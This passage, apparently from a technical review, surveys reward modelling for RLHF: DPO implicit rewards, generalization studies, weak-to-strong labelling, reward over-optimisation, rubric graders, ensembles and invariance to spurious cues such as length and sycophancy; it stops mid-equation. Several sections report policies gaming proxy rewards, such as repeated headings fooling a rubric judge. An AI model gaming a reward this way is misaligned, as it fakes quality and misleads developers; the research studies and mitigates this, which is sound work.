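E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the language model from which training began. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's, and β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this expression is

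π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, as c(x) does. The loss then contains only the two language models:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ).

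Training on this loss produces a policy that can also score responses. Its implicit reward is β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is high for responses that training has made more likely. Suppose β is 0.03, and training raises one response's log-probability by 10 and lowers another's by 20. The rewards then differ by 0.03 × 30 = 0.9, which gives the first response a predicted probability of 0.71 of being preferred.

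An explicit reward model applies a linear head to the hidden state at the end of the response. An implicit one computes the reward without such a head, using the response's log-probability, which is a sum over tokens, so every token adds its own term to the reward. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Any model trained with DPO provides an implicit reward without a separate reward model, so some developers use it to label new pairs for further rounds of training.

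### The comparison of 2024

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared how well explicit and implicit reward models rank unfamiliar responses in five shifted settings. In three of these, they trained on one dataset (UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or Anthropic's HH-RLHF) and tested on five others, which changed prompts, responses and labels together. They did this with three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

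The other two settings each isolated one kind of shift and used the 2-billion-parameter model. For prompt shift, the researchers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, labelled by the same annotators. For response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on its held-out prompts, but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit model did worse under both shifts.

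Lin and colleagues summarise the results as a mean drop of 3% for the implicit model and a maximum drop of 7%. Their detailed results show that the 3% is its shortfall against the explicit model, not a fall from its own in-distribution accuracy. Averaged over the three language models and three training sets, the explicit models scored 76.6% on their own test sets and 66.3% on other datasets, while the implicit models scored 76.7% and 63.5%. Both kinds were therefore at least 10 points less accurate on the other datasets, where they differed from each other by only about 3 points.

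The shortfall also depended on the training data. When the 2-billion-parameter model was trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit version scored about 1 point higher than the explicit version on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. On the original RewardBench, the implicit version averaged 60.1% and the explicit version 56.3%. When the training set was HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit version scored 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench. Nectar takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so it is not entirely new to models trained on either.

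Lin and colleagues also trained each explicit model for one pass through the data and each implicit model for two, at a fifth of the learning rate. They chose these settings for the best in-distribution accuracy on UltraFeedback. That is a reasonable way to compare two methods, but it leaves open whether the extra pass, rather than the form of the reward, caused some of the loss of accuracy on new data.

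### Judging without being able to generate

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. One proposed cause had been that implicit models have the harder task of learning both, because raising a response's reward means raising its probability.

Their proof constructs a policy by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Every correct response then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the model is perfectly accurate as a judge. Yet its chance of generating a correct response has grown by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, that factor is about 7, so a model that succeeded once in a million attempts would now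 succeed at most about seven times.

The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find one. Razin and colleagues therefore tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. A 1-billion-parameter implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, but generated no valid routes.

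They also tested two other possible causes of the gap. An implicit reward depends on the hidden states at every token, including those before the response's meaning is clear, but the gap persisted when they trained explicit models on the hidden states of all tokens. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, and removing this term did not eliminate the gap either.

### How training on one wording affects another

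Razin and colleagues instead trace the gap to the tokens themselves. They ask how one training step on a pair (x, y⁺, y⁻) changes the score of some other response y′ to a prompt x′. To keep the mathematics tractable, they freeze the network that produces the hidden states h and train only its last stage. For the explicit model, the change is

Δr(x′, y′) = η g × h(x′, y′) · ( h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ),

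where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. The tokens of y′ matter only through its hidden state. If two phrasings have similar hidden states, as phrasings with the same meaning often do, teaching the model to like one also teaches it to like the other.

For the implicit model, the trainable last stage is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. The change in reward becomes a sum over every pairing of a token in y′ with a token in the training responses. Each pairing contributes the similarity of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient ρ. For a token a in y′ and a token b in y⁺,

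ρ = 1[a = b] − P(a before b) − P(b before a) + Σᵥ P(v) P′(v).

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. "P(a before b)" means the probability of a at b's position, and "P(b before a)" means the probability of b at a's position. The last term measures how closely the model's predictions at the two positions agree.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "sure" 0.4 at both positions, with the rest spread thinly over many tokens. If both tokens are "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41. If the training response has "yes" and the new one has "sure", ρ is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49. Rewarding "yes" then lowers the reward of "sure", because raising the probability of "yes" takes probability away from "sure". Tokens in the rejected response have the opposite effect, so their synonyms can gain reward.

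Razin and colleagues also analyze a still simpler case, in which every response is a single token and both kinds of model can fit the training set perfectly. They prove that the implicit model then learns nothing about tokens that never appear as training responses, because training changes only the matrix rows for tokens that do. Two unseen tokens keep equal rewards, and since ties count as half right, accuracy on them stays at 50%. The explicit model's head converges to the direction that separates preferred from rejected hidden states by the widest margin, so it ranks an unseen pair correctly whenever the preferred response's hidden state lies further along that direction.

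Real training updates the whole network, and real responses are longer than one token, so the researchers tested the theory experimentally. They used prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, using four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%. This is far below the 50% that the single-token theorem predicts for unseen words, but negative values of ρ would produce it.

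In a third design, a language model is prompted to judge whether a response is good, and the probability of "Yes" is the reward. This reward is also a token probability, but the token is part of the verdict rather than the response. In these experiments it generalised like the explicit model, which supports the same account.

### Paraphrases, translations and mathematics

A model can learn little besides wording from eight hand-written responses, so Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison on ordinary data with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one group on UltraFeedback and another on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased UltraFeedback's test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

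| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics in RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better on reworded text, as the theory predicts, but their lead fell from 10.6 points before the rewording to 6.3 after it. If reliance on particular tokens were the whole cause, rewording should widen the lead. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test responses already differ in wording from the training responses. That is plausible, but the theory then predicts an explicit advantage with or without rewording, which makes it harder to test. The implicit models also started closer to chance,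 so they had less accuracy to lose.

The explicit models score 98.8% on RewardBench's mathematics, but part of that could come from recognising the LaTeX boxes around the correct answers in that set, which would be a surface cue. The 47-point gap there looks like the best evidence in the table, but it may overstate their advantage.

On mathematics and code, the implicit models trained on UltraFeedback were almost 10 points better than the explicit ones, so implicit models do not always generalise worse. The token-level account does not explain this result, and Razin and colleagues leave it to future work.

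The experiments with hand-written responses and paraphrases are good evidence about cause. Both kinds of model started from the same weights and saw the same pairs, so a difference in training data cannot explain a result of 100% against 2%. The size of the gap on ordinary data is less certain. On UltraFeedback's own test set, Lin and colleagues' implicit models trailed by at most 2.7 points, compared with 10.6 in Razin and colleagues' study. The two studies used different language models, which may explain the difference. Razin and colleagues tried several learning rates and values of β and found the same pattern each time.

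### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Explicit reward models also lose accuracy on new data, and Le and colleagues ask how much of the loss comes from weak supervision. They study weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. Researchers use it to simulate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The study adds three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL) to the three helpfulness datasets. Le and colleagues split each training set in half and trained a small teacher, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on the original labels of one half. The teacher then relabelled the other half with its predicted probabilities, and an 8-billion-parameter student learned to match them. They tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category, using Llama and Qwen models.

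Some students improved on their teachers only on familiar data. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but had no advantage on RAIL. Another, trained on HelpSteer3, scored 75.7% on that dataset but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing.

The full results in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* are more favorable to weak-to-strong training than the title suggests. Plainly trained students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets. Their average gain on those datasets was 2.4 points, twice the 1.2 points on their own. But they remained an average of 6.4 points behind models trained on the target dataset's original labels, compared with 1.0 point on their own datasets.

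### What the anchor recovers

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls the student's hidden states towards features peculiar to that dataset and away from more general ones it had before. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original language model and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × (average squared distance between the student's hidden states and the frozen copy's).

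The penalty applies to both responses in a pair, but only to response tokens at the last layer. It adds about 14% to training time, and developers can discard the frozen copy after training.

To measure drift, they compared each student's hidden states with the original model's. The largest changes were in the middle and final layers, and anchoring generally reduced them. But the students that drifted least did not transfer best. When the penalty was 100 times stronger, the HelpSteer3 student stayed closer to the original model, but its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful fell from 61.2% to 58.2%.

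They also froze each student trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a new linear head with HelpSteer3's original labels. With the new head, the plain student scored 55.1% on Anthropic Helpful, hardly better than before, while the anchored student scored 60.0%. The new head should have repaired the plain student if the old head had been the only problem, so at least part of the problem is in the hidden states. However, a student trained with a bonus for confident predictions, and no anchor, reached 59.0%.

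The next table shows how many points each Llama student gained over its teacher after training on HelpSteer3.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Bonus for confidence | −2.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Anchoring gives the best balance, but every alternative also improves transfer. The confidence bonus nearly matches it on both new datasets but loses accuracy on HelpSteer3. The results are therefore clearer evidence for limiting what the student learns from weak labels than for drift as the mechanism. The setup also favours the anchor, because Le and colleagues chose λ by its validation accuracy on HelpSteer3 before applying it elsewhere.

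Across all datasets and both model families, anchoring cut the average gap on new data by about a seventh, from 6.4 to 5.5 points. It sometimes lowered scores. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 59.4% on Anthropic Helpful with plain training and 56.8% with the anchor. Small differences between methods deserve caution because about two in five of the reported standard deviations over three runs are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, and the study doesn't explain why.

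### How much of the gap comes from the data

The anchor recovers little of the gap because weak labels cause little of it. Le and colleagues separate the effect of weak labels from that of changing datasets by also training the large model on the source dataset's original labels. These models still trail models trained on the target dataset by an average of 5.2 points. Replacing the original labels with a teacher's widens the gap by 1.2 points under plain training and by 0.2 with the anchor. By this measure, the anchor removes about four-fifths of the loss from weak labels but almost none of the loss from changing datasets.

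The 5.2-point gap is the average of 8.4 points across the helpfulness datasets and only 2.0 across the harmlessness ones, where some individual gaps are negative. A Llama model trained on RAIL's original labels scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%. The same reversal occurs with the Qwen models. RAIL is also smaller, with about 8,000 training pairs to PKU-SafeRLHF's 27,000.

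Differences in the data could explain why training on another dataset works better than training on the target, whereas a lack of transferable features in the model cannot. PKU-SafeRLHF may have noisier training labels than test labels, or RAIL's labels may reflect the same criteria more clearly. The two datasets may also share a spurious cue, such as response length. The preferred response is the longer one in only 38% of PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs and 34% of RAIL's, so a model that favoured short answers would beat chance on both.

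Le and colleagues could not tell these causes apart, because they neither kept the prompts and responses fixed while changing only the labels nor matched the datasets for size and length before comparing them.

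## Policies trained against a reward model

Benchmarks test reward models on fixed answers, but in RLHF the answers change as the language model is trained against the reward model. This may be one reason scores on RewardBench 2 were a poor guide to which reward model would train a language model well.

### Why optimisation shifts the responses

Developers usually sample the answers in preference pairs from the initial policy, before optimisation. The reward model therefore learns mostly from answers that this policy often gives, and optimisation then moves the policy away from them. According to the formula behind DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(r / β), up to a constant. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. An answer that the initial policy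 gave once in 20,000 attempts can therefore become common, even if the preference data contain nothing like it.

The optimiser also selects for the reward model's mistakes. Some of the many rare answers will get scores that are much too high, and a search for high scores finds these first. Over-optimisation begins when the true quality of the answers falls while the learned score keeps rising.

It can happen without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The standard formula for the resulting KL divergence from the initial policy is

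KL = log n − (n − 1) / n,

which gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

### Proxy and gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and its score is the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer with the higher gold reward was labelled as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against the score of one of these smaller models, the proxy reward, and tracked the gold reward.

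Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward over the initial policy closely followed two curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d (α − β d)
reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the one in DPO. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement is lost. The gold reward peaks at d = α / 2β, where the gain is α² / 4β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at d = 2.5, reached by picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain returns to zero at d = 5. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small changes to the policy.

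Gao and colleagues link each coefficient to a kind of error. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then selecting for a high proxy reward raises the gold reward by only a fraction of the proxy gain,

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy reward, but it cannot make the gold reward fall, because the gold reward still rises half as fast as the proxy reward. The fall, and so most of β, must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it to response shift. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but not at the lengths an optimised policy reaches. They infer this from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately.

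Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

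The formula also suggests a benefit from collecting new preference data during training. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and each new reward model has the same α and β, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d (α − β log d + β log k).

Four rounds would therefore add 1.39 βd. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment.

### One riddle, up to 30,000 answers

Their appendix shows best-of-n sampling on a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy has 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy reward model has 12 million.

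| n | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On one question, the proxy model picks the right answer from ten candidates. From 100, it picks one that it scores much higher, and the gold reward drops by 0.82. The gold reward then recovers, so the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

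The last row also shows a limit of the method. The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. Gold reward in these experiments measures agreement with a larger model, so a policy could also exploit that model's mistakes without lowering its gold reward.

### How much optimisation the data support

More preference data improved the gold reward, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the size of the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and choosing it results in a KL divergence of about log n. If the rewards are known perfectly, the gain therefore grows as the square root of the KL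 divergence K.

Preference data limit that knowledge. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so no method can reliably find anything better than the best of those. Combining the two limits, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Beyond a KL divergence of about log M, further optimisation has nothing to learn from and risks exploiting errors.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is strong for steeply diminishing returns but weaker for this exact formula. The number of prompts also rose with M, from 2 to 1,000, so some of the benefit could come from more varied prompts. They tested best-of-n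 selection and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

### A rubric as the reward

For tasks with no checkable answer, many developers now use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model acts as judge and marks every criterion as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0). The reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K).

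Unlike a learned scalar reward model, such a grader needs no training on preference pairs and has no linear head. Its scores are on a fixed scale, so they have no free constant. Each score is already a sum of labelled terms, which is what decomposing a learned score is meant to recover.

A policy can still exploit it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on new prompts with different rubrics. The training judge graded the answers to give the proxy score, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded them to give the gold score.

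In the medical run with the largest model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

The two scores could move in opposite directions if the gold judge's errors changed with the policy's style, but not if a judge were too lenient by a fixed amount. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined individual criteria. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge credited 41.5% of criteria that the gold judge rejected, and rejected only 2.5% that the gold judge credited. Late answers to the science questions were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. All of them reached the length limit, so some of the fall in the gold score may come from answers being cut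 off. A reward term with a clear label such as "well-organized" can evidently stop tracking that property under optimisation.

### Dropping criteria at random

As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* removes a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Tests always use the full rubric.

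Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by half a point on each of eight criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 0.7 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a much less reliable reward than broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

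The table shows the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, in per cent.

| Model | Test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

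Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. In the largest science run, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks differed little. A developer who can check the gold score regularly would do better to stop training at the peak, which was 67.5% in that run even without dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who cannot tell when to stop.

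Most of the results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, training the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with about half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, which is slightly below the 23.2% without dropout. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are more than twice this 3.1-point difference, but none of the medical gains exceeds it, so they may be due to variation between runs.

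Many rubrics state the same requirement in several ways, so when one criterion is dropped, a duplicate can keep rewarding the same trick. If two duplicates are each dropped independently half the time, both are gone only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria as a group, which removes both half the time, and they report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, comes from comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, independent dropout did better, by 26.2% to 25.1%.

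### Penalising disagreement

A scalar reward model has no list of criteria to drop, but developers can train several models and compare their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, varying only the starting values of the linear head and the order of the examples. They combined the scores in three ways:

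- the mean;
- the lowest score, called worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, called uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Suppose the five models score one answer 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.1, and another 5.0, 1.5, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5. The second answer has the higher mean (2.2 to 2.0) because of one extreme score. The first has the higher minimum (1.8 to 1.4) and the higher mean after subtracting the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 (1.99 to 1.22).

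Coste and colleagues tested the ensembles on best-of-n selection and on policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and in some experiments flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three methods improved the final gold score, by roughly 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, but the two cautious methods showed none.

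Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. The cautious methods reduced it but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's final gold score.

Reward models trained on the same pairs can all learn the same spurious cue, and then the ensemble agrees on the wrong answer. The Bradley–Terry loss also lets each model add an arbitrary constant c(x) to its scores for a prompt x. If one model's constant is far below the others' on some prompt, that model always gives the lowest score there, and an ensemble that uses the lowest score is no better than a single model. Subtracting each model's average score on a common set of answers to the prompt from its scores would remove this second problem.

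Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less, because its three linear heads share one network. Policies trained with PPO against it reached a similar gold reward to policies trained against three separate models. Because the heads share a network, they are presumably even more likely than separate models to make the same errors.

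### Preparing for a harder mixture of data

Distributionally robust training tries to prepare a single reward model for distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions within a total-variation distance ρ of the training data. Total-variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

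In practice, the algorithm reweights the pairs in each small training batch. In a batch of ten, every pair starts with a weight of 0.1. With ρ = 0.2, the algorithm moves all the weight from the two lowest-loss pairs to the highest-loss pair, which then counts three times as much as before. With ρ = 1, only the highest-loss pair counts, and that pair will often be mislabeled.

A radius of 0.2 gave the best average accuracy on RewardBench, 72.9% compared with 72.3% for ordinary training. The standard errors over five runs were 0.5 and 0.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Larger radii lowered average accuracy sharply, to 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at 1.

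Mandal and colleagues also trained policies with a robust version of PPO. They measured how often each policy gave the preferred response in a test pair a higher probability than the rejected one, which is still accuracy on fixed answers. They did not report the gold reward of answers that the policies wrote, so the study does not show whether the method reduces over-optimisation. It may not help much, because reweighting can emphasise rare pairs in the training data but cannot add the answers missing from those data, which are the ones an optimiser is likely to find.

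### A bottleneck that exposes outliers

*InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model that limits how much information about an answer can reach the score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended it with a penalty for use during reinforcement learning. The network turns each answer into a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of a latent vector s. It draws s from these normal distributions, and a small second network converts s into the reward. Training minimises

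preference loss + β × KL(distribution of s ‖ standard normal distribution).

An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every answer adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.8. Training therefore favors an informative entry only if it helps predict preferences enough to offset what it adds to the KL term. This should remove details unrelated to the labels, but it gives no reason to remove a spurious cue such as length, which predicts the labels in training.

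The latent vectors have a second use. Miao and colleagues compute their mean m and covariance Σ for answers from the policy before reinforcement learning. They then measure how far a new answer lies from these with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)),

which counts a deviation as larger if it lies in a direction in which the original answers varied little. If the vectors are normally distributed, a chi-squared test gives the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed. The researchers flag answers for which this is below 1%, and use the share of flagged answers to monitor training. They can also subtract a multiple of D from the reward.

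Answers that GPT-4 judged to be exploiting the reward model, for example by being repetitive or overcautious, consistently lay far from the initial policy's answers across four language models and 15 datasets. Unlike the energy score, which responds only to low rewards, this distance can flag an unfamiliar answer with a very high reward. Adding a constant to the reward also leaves the distance unchanged. But an unusually good answer may lie far from anything the initial policy wrote, so it could be flagged too.

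Miao and colleagues tested the method on policies trained with PPO, using GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers. Policies trained with InfoRM, without the distance penalty, clearly beat those trained with an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty. The next table shows the percentage of wins and losses for InfoRM against a stronger baseline, policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

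| Policy | Helpfulness: won | Helpfulness: lost | Harmlessness: won | Harmlessness: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 | 9.9 | 34.9 | 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 | 9.1 | 37.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 37.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 | 12.1 | 25.1 | 27.3 |

InfoRM won easily on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it lost more often than it won with two of the four models. Adding the distance penalty reversed the result for Qwen, where InfoRM then won 33.9% of comparisons and lost 27.1%. InfoRM also beat Coste and colleagues' three kinds of ensemble in most comparisons, but the main tables do not include an ensemble with the small KL penalty that Coste and colleagues found necessary. GPT-4 both chose the winners and identified the exploitative answers, so any bias it has affects both sets of results.

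## Separating quality from spurious cues in the representation

An information bottleneck can leave a spurious cue such as length in place. To remove such a cue, developers need an assumption about which properties of a response should affect its score, and preference labels do not supply one. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 express this assumption in terms of cause and effect.

### What an invariant reward ignores

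These methods all assume that a response has two kinds of factors. Some, such as correctness, should affect the reward. Others, such as length or a flattering first sentence, should not, although they may predict the label. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes a diagram with one arrow from the true reward to the label and another directly from the spurious factor to the label, because annotators have biases. A reward model trained on the labels learns both influences, and more data of the same kind will not separate them.

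The property they want comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), a paper on testing text classifiers. Let Z be the spurious factor, and let T(z) be the prompt and response that would have occurred if Z had been z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′.

When the factor is length, T(100) is an answer of 100 words, and T(50) is the answer the same writer would have given in 50 words, with the same correctness, clarity and tone. If a reward model adds 0.01 points per word, it scores the longer version 0.5 higher and predicts that version will be preferred with probability 0.62. An invariant model gives both versions the same score.

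Such pairs are hard to produce for length because cutting half the words usually cuts some content too. The altered items in reWordBench approximate such pairs for cues that are easier to edit. Without them, researchers have to rely on some consequence of invariance that they can observe in ordinary data.

### Equal scores at every length

In Wang and colleagues' diagram, the part of a response that length does not influence is also statistically independent of length. An invariant reward depends only on that part, so its scores should have the same distribution among short responses as among long ones. Wang and colleagues turn this into a penalty. They sort responses into 10 to 30 bins by length and compare the scores in every pair of bins, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

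MMD(P, Q) = max over f of (average of f under P − average of f under Q)².

Here f ranges over a large set of smooth functions, so the measure detects differences in spread and shape as well as in the average. It is zero when the two distributions match. The reward model then minimises

loss = preference loss + λ × (sum of MMD over all pairs of bins).

Matching distributions and counterfactual invariance can each hold without the other. Wang and colleagues say that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. However, their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, suggests that independence is not always necessary.

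In that test, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with a probability of 80% and to the rejected one with a probability of 20%. About 80% of the responses with the phrase are therefore preferred, and about 20% of those without it. A perfect reward model that gives 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one, regardless of the phrase, would average about 0.8 on the first group and 0.2 on the second, so it would still be penalized.

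Making the comparison separately within the preferred responses and within the rejected ones removes the problem, and Wang and colleagues also tried this conditional version. They trained policies from Llama-3 8B with PPO and measured the share of test prompts on which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. It was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. However, the user suggested the correct answer in every prompt, so the phrase was true whenever the answer was correct. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, but it does not test whether the policy stops agreeing with false claims.

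The free constant c(x) lets a model satisfy the unconditional penalty while remaining biased. Suppose answers to a prompt have an average length m, and one answer's length is m + d. Score it as d − m. Since m is the same for every answer to the prompt, this model always prefers the longer of two answers. But if m and d are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then

Cov(d − m, d + m) = Var(d) − Var(m) = 0,

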